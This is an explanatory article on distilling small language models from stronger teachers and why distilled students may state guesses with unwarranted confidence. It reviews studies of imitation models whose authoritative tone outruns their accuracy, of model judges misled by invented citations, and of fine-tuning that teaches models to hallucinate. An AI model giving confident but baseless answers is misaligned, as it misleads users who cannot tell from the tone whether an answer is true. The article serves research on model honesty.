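# Honesty risks when small models are distilled from the outputs of stronger teachers

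## What is distillation, and what does honesty mean for a distilled model?

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. The usual motive is to save money, since a small model that answers nearly as well is cheaper to run, and its owner can also keep it on private hardware. The honesty risk is that a student readily picks up its teacher's fluent, assured way of answering but may not acquire the knowledge that justified the assurance. Without that knowledge, it states guesses as if they were facts.

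A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining sets those probabilities by training the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and gives the model most of its knowledge of the world. The resulting base model can continue documents but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, until it behaves like an assistant. *On-Policy Distillation*, an explainer from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this last stage as eliciting behaviour, with world knowledge coming from pretraining and specialist knowledge from a "mid-training" stage in between. Most distillation happens late, when the student's factual knowledge is largely fixed.

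### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a question asks for a year, and the teacher's probabilities are 50% for 1912, 40% for 1913 and 10% for 1921 (treating each year as one token). The form of distillation determines how much of this information is passed to the student. In the formulas below, *q* is the teacher's probabilities, *p* is the student's, *x* is the question, and *y* is a text whose *t*-th token is *y*ₜ.

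Imitation uses only the written answer. The teacher writes "1912", and training makes that text more probable for the student:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_t \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

where *ŷ* is the teacher's text. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher in place of a human writer, and anyone who can buy access to a model can do it. The 40% on 1913 is gone. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation and measured how much of the teacher's distribution a single output holds. It was 1.3% on average for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. The method worked well regardless, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. That is less surprising than it looks, since much of the missing 98% is presumably other good wordings of the same sentence. With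 a date, the missing part is the teacher's doubt.

Soft labels give the student the whole distribution at each step:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_t \sum_a q(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *a* runs over every token in the vocabulary. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the small probabilities are informative. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its chance of being a carrot, and the ratio reveals how the classifier generalises. They often softened the teacher's distribution further by dividing its raw scores by a "temperature" above 1. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. Trained on the large network's soft labels, the smaller one made 74. They then removed every 3 from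 the student's training images. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, having learned about them only from the probabilities attached to other digits.

Minimising the soft-label loss is the same as minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are as an average log-ratio. Forward KL takes the average over the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL takes it over the student's:

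$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)} \quad \text{(forward)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} \quad \text{(reverse)}$$

The soft-label loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy, which training can't change. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when it doesn't, as is the case with small students. Forward KL is large when the student assigns low probability to text that is likely under the teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that a low-capacity student trained this way usually spreads its probability over everything the teacher might write and puts some on text that makes no sense. Reverse KL is large when the student assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the teacher, and it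 lets the student concentrate on one of the teacher's main options and drop the others.

In the example of the year, suppose a student has become surer than its teacher and puts 90% on 1912, 9% on 1913 and 1% on 1921. Its forward KL is 0.53 and its reverse KL is 0.37. A student that is less sure than the teacher, with a third on each year, has a forward KL of 0.16 and a reverse KL of 0.21. In this example at least, reverse KL penalises excess certainty less than forward KL does, and excess doubt more.

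On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, and it changes who writes. The student produces the answer, and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of it:

$$L_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The reason for the switch is that a student trained on its teacher's texts is never trained on its own mistakes. After an early mistake, it has to continue a text unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the argument to older work on imitation learning, where a small error rate ε per step can accumulate, at worst, to a total error of order εT² over T steps. Training on the learner's own attempts can reduce this to order εT, provided the expert can recover from the learner's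 mistakes.

Thinking Machines gives an example of the teacher's scores, using a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger Qwen3 teacher, which solves the problem, heavily penalized the tokens where the student started to go wrong. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. So the scores measure how the teacher would have continued the student's text, not whether the text is true.

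In a variant called self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher also sees a hint or reference solution (privileged context) that the student won't have when deployed.

Which form of distillation someone can use depends partly on their access to the teacher. Soft labels and on-policy distillation need the teacher's token probabilities. Nathan Lambert adds, in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, that the teacher and student normally have to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. These methods therefore work best within a laboratory's own model family. An outsider who wants to copy a closed model is mostly limited to imitation.

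None of the three losses contains a term for truth or for what the student knows. Each pushes the student to behave like the teacher. A student that matched the teacher on every possible question would also have the teacher's knowledge, so its confidence would be as justified as the teacher's. Real students roughly match the teacher on the training questions, but on other questions they copy the teacher's confident manner without having the knowledge to support it.

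### Being right, being calibrated, abstaining and lying

People use "honest" loosely of language models, and four different properties get mixed up.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, so a model can be correct by luck. A model that gives a wrong answer but says it is unsure has not been dishonest.

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that suits distillation. For a question *x*, let μ(*x*) be the probability that the deployed model, answering from the question alone, gets it right. A calibrated model's stated confidence equals μ(*x*) on average. This probability depends on which model is answering. If a teacher is right 95% of the time on some kind of question and says so, its statement is honest. A student that has learned to repeat that statement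 word for word, but is right 40% of the time, is badly miscalibrated.

Abstention is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". A well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily abstain when it is unsure, since it can attach an accurate "10%" to a wild guess and still offer the guess. A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless. In tests where the model has no documents to consult, researchers usually count a wrong answer as a hallucination when the model could have abstained.

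Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something one believes is false and wanting the listener to believe it. To show that a model lied, one would need more than a wrong answer; one would need evidence that the model represented the truth and wrote something else.

The risk in distillation is mostly unwarranted confidence, which requires no intent to deceive. Citing Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study of models that imitated ChatGPT, Thinking Machines says that a student can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. The student can do this without representing its answer as false, and it may have no better answer to conceal. The effect on the reader is much the same as that of deception, because the answer's tone no longer indicates whether it is true.

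### Measuring unwarranted assurance

Researchers need to express a model's confidence as a number before they can check it. They either get this number from the token probabilities or, as Zhang and colleagues do, instruct the model to end its answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85".

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

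Suppose a student model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. If it states 90% confidence every time, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 50 points and its Brier score is 0.4 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.49. If it states 40% every time, the gap is zero and the Brier score falls to 0.24. Stating 40% is honest about the student's overall record, but it doesn't help a user tell whether a particular answer is right, because the student gives the same confidence for the 60 wrong answers as for the 40 right ones.

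To see what would help, suppose the student is right on 35 of the 50 questions in its stronger subjects and on 5 of the other 50. The last column of the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with no credit for ties. This measure comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Confidence stated | Overconfidence gap | Calibration error | Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong |
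|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 40% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 70% on stronger subjects, 10% on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 10% on stronger subjects, 70% on the rest | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The overconfidence gap can be zero even when a student is badly calibrated. The student in the bottom row is more confident where it is less accurate, but the gap is still zero because the errors cancel. The row above it shows how calibration can support abstention. If that student declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 50%, its wrong answers drop from 60 to 15, though it also loses 5 right ones. A student that states 40% confidence on every question can't abstain selectively, because any threshold makes it answer either everything or nothing.

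Real models look much like the top row. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), on science questions before applying any distillation of their own. It was right 31% of the time and stated 89.7% confidence on average, a gap of almost 59 points. But Qwen's developers had already used a large teacher to train their small models, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), so these figures don't describe an untouched base model.

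### From soft labels to the recipes of 2026

Rich Caruana and collaborators first showed that one small model could learn what a large ensemble of models had learned. Hinton and colleagues developed the idea in 2015 and called it distillation, and a year later Kim and Rush extended it from single predictions to whole sentences. For a while, the best-known distilled language models were compact classifiers such as DistilBERT. Chat models then made it popular to train on a stronger model's finished answers. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used only about 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, by Lambert's figures, and Vicuna, another early open chat model, was trained the same way, according to a MindStudio guide. By 2025, OpenThoughts 3, an open set of reasoning examples, had about a thousand times as many tokens as Alpaca. On-policy distillation of language models developed in 2023 and 2024 with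 two methods, MiniLLM and GKD. Most of the public heard of distillation in early 2025, when, according to Quanta Magazine, unnamed sources alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it to extract knowledge from OpenAI's o1 without permission. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller models on the output of its own model, R1.

Distillation is routine in 2026. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry standard and says smaller companies use it extensively to make small or specialised models. The largest developers use it too. Hugging Face's overview from July lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had more than ten teachers. Distillation is attractive partly because it can take less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites Qwen team figures in which on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4% on a set of competition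 mathematics problems in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

It is less clear how much imitation still contributes to the strongest open models. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that its share of final performance is shrinking as developers scale up reinforcement learning, but that it remains a key step for seeding reasoning behaviour and is probably very useful when a model enters a new domain.

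The newer recipes also use different teachers. Hugging Face notes that these are usually no bigger than the student and are copies of the same base model, each trained further in one field such as mathematics or code. Teacher and student then share their pretraining, so the difference in their knowledge should be fairly small. It is likely to be much larger when a small model learns from the written answers of a frontier system with a different base and far more parameters. That is still the cheapest kind of distillation and the only one available to most outsiders.

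## Does a student copy its teacher's competence or only its style?

Much of the belief that imitation transfers style and not competence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). In early 2023, open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed to be catching up with it for very little money. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people concluded that the owners of closed models would soon have no advantage. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by training a series of such models. People liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but benchmark scores were hardly better than before the training, and sometimes worse. The belief holds up fairly well for factual knowledge, but later work has shown that a good deal of competence also transfers in mathematics, code and reasoning.

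### The ChatGPT imitation study

In the conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The researchers collected their main dataset without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted so many of their chats online. It held about 50,000 examples from the site ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a corpus that compares ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

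About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings.

On the Natural Questions benchmark, however, which tests factual knowledge about Wikipedia topics, the 13B model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, and the 7B model's fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Extra imitation data also brought little or no improvement in general knowledge, programming or school mathematics. The form of the answers did change. The last column below compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling for how similar two answers can be.

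| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
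| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The student learned the authoritative tone first, and had fully acquired it by 20 million tokens, when it still used lists only about half as often as it should have.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how actor-critic methods improve over REINFORCE, both of which train a program by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's choices according to the reward that followed, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a critic, a second component that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's answer explains roughly this. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an opening overview, a numbered list of differences and a closing paragraph that starts with "Overall". But the first item on its list says that actor-critic methods use a single critic whereas REINFORCE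 uses a separate one for each action, and the fourth item repeats the mistake. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, so the answer gets the main difference between the methods wrong. Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer completely inaccurate, but nothing in its wording would warn a reader who didn't already know the subject.

### Where "style, not competence" goes too far

A model's score can drop from 20 to 15 without the model having forgotten anything. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Natural Questions counts only exact matches, so a chattier answer may be marked wrong even when it contains the right name.

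They also tried imitation aimed at a single task. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27 and the 7B model's from 17 to 22. Summarisation was scored by word overlap with a reference summary. There, the 13B model rose from 27.3 to 30.7 with the broad dataset and to 33.6 with ChatGPT's summaries, while ChatGPT itself scored 39.9. So a student can close much of the gap on a narrow task, even though broad imitation barely narrows it.

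The 6,000 pairs probably taught LLaMA to recall facts it had already learned in pretraining, since they are unlikely to have contained many of the facts in the test. The researchers favour this view of fine-tuning in general, and they warn that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess. This view also fits their other results, in which a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores far more than extra imitation data did.

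The student's output also became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew, because it learned to decline the kinds of request that ChatGPT declined. These refusals are easier to copy than an honest "I don't know", because an abusive request is abusive whichever model receives it, while whether a question is too hard depends on the model.

The researchers list several confounders. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in ChatGPT's pretraining data, which may have included some test questions and inflated its scores. They fine-tuned the student only on finished answers, and using ChatGPT to give feedback on the student's attempts might have worked better. They also collected data in simple ways, and choosing the queries more cleverly might have taught the student more. They called imitation "a false promise" in the preprint but softened that conclusion in the conference paper, where they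 accept that imitation is useful for following instructions and avoiding toxic output but find that it falls short in many other ways.

### Reasoning skill does transfer

The ChatGPT study came before reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When DeepSeek and Qwen released open-weight reasoning models, anyone could train a student on the reasoning as well as the answers.

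A student's gains in competence can be large. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. Both tests check the final result, so a change of tone could not have produced these gains.

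Li and colleagues then took 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in various ways to find out which part of the solutions the student was learning from.

| Training solutions | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
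| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All phrases like "wait" and "let me think again" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |

The student didn't need most of the numbers to be correct, and it didn't need the typical phrases, but it did need the steps to follow from one another. After training on solutions with two-thirds of the steps missing (last row), it used reasoning phrases 45 times as often as the original model, wrote nine times as much, and was worse at mathematics. So a student can acquire the look of careful reasoning without the skill. Ordinary distillation also transfers the look. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student of DeepSeek-R1 used human-like phrases and logical connectors in similar proportions to its teacher.

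A 32B student is hardly small, and it had probably learned most of the mathematics already. It is less clear whether distillation lets a small model solve problems it could not solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that it did for a 7B student of DeepSeek-R1, and attributed this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, disagree about the cause. With QwQ-32B as the teacher, they trained a 1.5B model only on problems it had already solved at least once in 256 attempts, so that the training would add better reasoning but no new knowledge. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%. But when given many attempts at each problem, it solved no more of them than before, and could no longer solve some of the hardest.

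For comparison, Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek's own 1.5B student, which was trained on 800,000 R1 responses. In 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once, against 56.7% for the base model. They conclude that reasoning patterns improve accuracy, but that only new knowledge extends the range of problems a student can solve. I'd be cautious about the second claim because their own student saw at most 30,000 responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of new knowledge from that of more training data. The AIME also has only 30 problems, so the difference between DeepSeek's student and the base model is four problems.

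Imitation can also fail to transfer skills. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) reports that a 7B coding model didn't improve by imitating frontier models. It did improve through reinforcement learning on programming tasks those models had put together, with each attempt checked by running the code.

### Why facts are harder to pass on

In ordinary text, knowledge and skill are hard to tell apart. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated them with an artificial task. Their "facts" were entries in random tables that turn two digits into one. No rule connects the entries, so a model has to memorise each one. The "skill" was doing seven table look-ups in the right order in a branching calculation, which requires remembering one intermediate result while working out another.

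Tang and Yang applied on-policy distillation with reverse KL to four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The students began with 20 lookup tables and could do calculations without branches. One teacher had also learned five more tables, and another had learned to handle branches. On branching patterns that had appeared in no model's training, students of the branching teacher averaged 79.1%, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the teacher with extra tables got only 13.1% of single look-ups in the new tables right, and 0.5% of calculations that needed a new table at every step.

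The students' mistakes look a lot like the actor-critic answer. A student that hadn't learned the new tables still set out every step in the proper format, carried each result forward and gave a final answer, but it wrote 0135 where the table gave 8135.

The choice of loss explains much of the difference. When Tang and Yang replaced reverse KL with forward KL, accuracy on the new facts rose from 11% to 54% for a Qwen student and from 33% to 94% for a Gemma student. It made almost no difference whether the student or the teacher had written the text. The reason is visible in the gradients, which determine how strongly training pushes on the student's raw score *z* for a token *a*:

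$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_a} = p(a) - q(a), \qquad \frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}{\partial z_a} = p(a)\left[\log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right]$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while the student gives it 0.1%. Forward KL pushes up the right token's logit with a gradient of 0.989. With reverse KL the gradient is only 0.0115, about 86 times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's own probability for that token. Under reverse KL, a student that gives a fact almost no probability therefore learns it very slowly. This should be less of a problem when the student learns a new procedure, since it presumably already considers the right next step possible.

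The pattern also appeared in a more natural test, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student. Tang and Yang gathered 809 questions about events of 2026, whose answers the student couldn't have learned in pretraining. The teacher answered 84.6% of them correctly, but after reverse-KL distillation on those questions, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the same student's score on new competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of only 13 problems out of 201.

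Forward KL can only transfer facts to which the teacher assigns high probability, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained 1B students with soft labels from larger models. Moderate distillation from the start of pretraining improved both reasoning and factual recall. Distillation in mid-training still improved reasoning, but the students learned facts more slowly than they would have from plain text.

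He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's confidence, which was much higher on mathematics and instructions than on general web text. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most sure of and 5% of those it was least sure of. The teacher therefore gave only a vague signal on most of what the student had left to learn, and for the least certain facts the push towards the right answer was about half as strong as in ordinary training. They kept most of the benefits of both distillation and ordinary training by distilling only where the teacher was confident and using the original text elsewhere. With a 7B teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point.

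Another, simpler reason is probably repetition. A student trained on 17,000 worked solutions sees many thousands of examples of checking a step or giving up on a dead end, in many settings. A minor historical date may appear once or never, and learning one date doesn't help with the next. This would explain why targeted imitation and forward KL can teach facts that the training data covers, while broad imitation doesn't give a student the rest of what its teacher knows. A distilled model may therefore use the same confident tone for algebra, where it is justified, and for a question about an obscure treaty, where it isn't.

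### Is a stronger teacher a better one?

If competence transfers, we might expect the most competent teacher to produce the best student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 teachers and five students in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* Each student trained on each teacher's solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for some of the teacher-student pairs.

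| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B student | LLaMA-3.1-8B student | Qwen-3-14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 30.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |

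The smallest student learned most from an 8B teacher and less from DeepSeek-R1, a teacher more than 80 times as large. All three students learned less from GPT-OSS-120B than from Magistral-Small, which is far weaker at math. Yang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar ways of reasoning are harder for students to learn, and they propose a measure of how well a solution suits a particular student.

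In pretraining, a stronger teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that its small models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that teachers weaker than the student can still improve it, and that strengthening a teacher further can make the student worse. In *ForkLeft* (2026), however, every step up in teacher strength brought a larger gain. The students there were diffusion models, which don't have to write text from left to right. An 8B student improved by 1.5 points with an 8B teacher and by 3.2 points with a 30B one.

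One teacher may be better than another for one quality and worse for a different one. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a 0.6B model to summarise news articles. Learning from an 8B reasoning teacher closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained student and that teacher, while learning from an ordinary teacher of the same size brought no improvement. But 22 of the test articles were short excerpts with little to summarise. On these, a panel of model judges found 55% of the summaries faithful when the student had learned from the reasoning teacher, compared with 74% when it had learned from the ordinary one. Chaganti acknowledges that so few articles give only a hint, but one would expect this sort of failure if a student learns to write a full, polished summary even when it lacks the material.

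### What fooled the raters, and whether it still works

The crowd workers in the ChatGPT study had little of the expertise or time needed to check answers. Gudibande and colleagues left out coding prompts because they didn't trust the workers to judge them. They concluded that even on the remaining prompts, people without expertise too often chose answers that merely sounded confident and correct. When GPT-4 judged the answers, its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did.

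Models now do much of this judging, and many of them favor well-formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation that chat assistants use for headings and lists. Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during training, are also susceptible to several such biases. A developer who relies on them may reward a student for its presentation.

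It is much harder to make a judge prefer a wrong answer to a right one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and right answers to sound tentative. They also tried giving the wrong answers professional formatting or made-up citations. The table shows how often three judges still picked the right answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer sounds certain | Wrong answer is well formatted | Wrong answer cites invented authorities |
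|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 97.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.2% | 51.0% |

So a confident tone alone rarely misleads these judges any more. The test was fairly easy for them, though, because the questions for the first and last columns come from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark from 2022. A judge that can produce the right answer doesn't need to rely on tone. Confident wording could well sway judges more on questions like the actor-critic one, if the judge is as weak on the subject as the student.

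Invented authorities misled the judges much more effectively, and Gemma did no better than chance against them. Warning the judges about this trick helped a good deal, bringing Claude to 90.6% and Gemma to 74.8%. Asking for a reconsideration helped less. Claude corrected only 28 of its 106 wrong judgments when it reviewed them. It typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still found its original judgment unbiased.

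## Why does training on answers a model does not know teach it to guess?

Fine-tuning rewards a model for making the training answer more probable, whether or not the model had any basis for that answer. If it had none, it can memorise the answer, which helps only with that question, or it can learn to guess answers of the right kind. John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2023 that training a model to copy a better-informed source therefore leads it to hallucinate, and later experiments support much of the argument. Those experiments also showed that a model can lose answers it used to get right.

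### The argument from behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy what a demonstrator does. The trouble starts when the demonstrator acts on information that the model lacks. Let *x* be a question, *y* the answer, and *h* whatever the demonstrator knows about the matter. To someone who can't see *h*, the demonstrator's answers follow the distribution

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

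A model that copies this distribution in effect picks a plausible value of *h* and then writes what a demonstrator who knew that value would have written. Suppose a teacher knows that a minor painter was born in Lyon and writes "She was born in Lyon." A student that has never come across the painter picks a likely town and states it without hedging, because it learned from a teacher that had no reason to hedge. If the demonstrator instead knows less than the model, every "I don't know" on a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold what it knows.

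Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts built in pretraining. According to The Decoder's account of his talk, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads answers off this graph. If the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the graph contains the answer, the model learns to report facts in its graph. If the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the graph doesn't contain the answer, the model learns to answer anyway. This happens even though the training answer, *Solo*, is correct. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate more for this reason. Researchers later tested this prediction with a small and a large LLaMA.

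Goldberg (2023) wrote that supervised training "teaches the model to lie". This goes too far in the ordinary sense of lying, since the model need not represent its answer as false. When a model is trained on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise the question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. But fine-tuning is meant to make the model generalise, and the behaviour that generalises from such a pair is making things up. Goldberg applied this argument to the open models then being trained on GPT outputs. Their base models knew different facts from OpenAI's, so they would learn to invent answers where GPT knew more and might learn to abstain where GPT knew less.

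Both of them thought reinforcement learning was part of the remedy, because it scores the model's own answers and so can penalize a wrong guess. Goldberg noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so it may first need some supervised examples of abstention.

Nothing in the imitation loss discourages guessing, but we can't infer from this how much a student will guess, or on which questions. Schulman thought that models could often tell, at least on simple questions, whether they knew the answer. But a student will use that ability only if its training answers differ between questions it knows the answer to and questions it doesn't, and they don't differ when every answer is equally confident.

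### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues turned the argument into a mechanism that can be tested. In Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a fine-tuning example counts as unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on its question. Such examples are hard to learn one by one. The model can still lower its loss on all of them together by finding the single distribution of answers that fits them best:

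$$g = \arg\min_{r} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(r, s_i)$$

Here *U* is the set of unfamiliar examples, *s*ᵢ is the training answer (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function) for question *i*, and ℓ is the loss. Each candidate *r* is a distribution over answers that stays the same for every question, so the best candidate, *g*, is a guess that ignores the question. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

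A training set might ask where 100 people were born, none of whom the base model knows anything about. Forty were born in London, 30 in Paris, 20 in Chicago and 10 in Vienna. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand cities has an average loss of ln 1000, or 6.91. It can't tell these people apart, but it can cut the loss to 1.28 by learning how common each city is among the answers. The table shows how the best guess changes with the training answers.

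| Training answers for the 100 people | Best blind guess | Average loss | Fallback for a new unfamiliar person |
|---|---|---|---|
| True birthplaces | 40% London, 30% Paris, 20% Chicago, 10% Vienna | 1.28 | A plausible city |
| "I don't know" for everyone | 100% "I don't know" | 0 | Abstention |
| "I don't know" for a random half | 50% "I don't know", 20% London, 15% Paris, 10% Chicago, 5% Vienna | 1.33 | Abstention half the time, otherwise a city |

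In the first row, the model assigns London a probability of only 40%. The reader doesn't see the model's probabilities, only a sentence that states a city as fact, like the sentences in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training separate copies of Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. In the first set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar questions kept the even spread, but the unfamiliar ones all had B or C as the answer. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C. The second pattern is hard to explain unless the model learned how to guess from the answers to the unfamiliar training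 questions.

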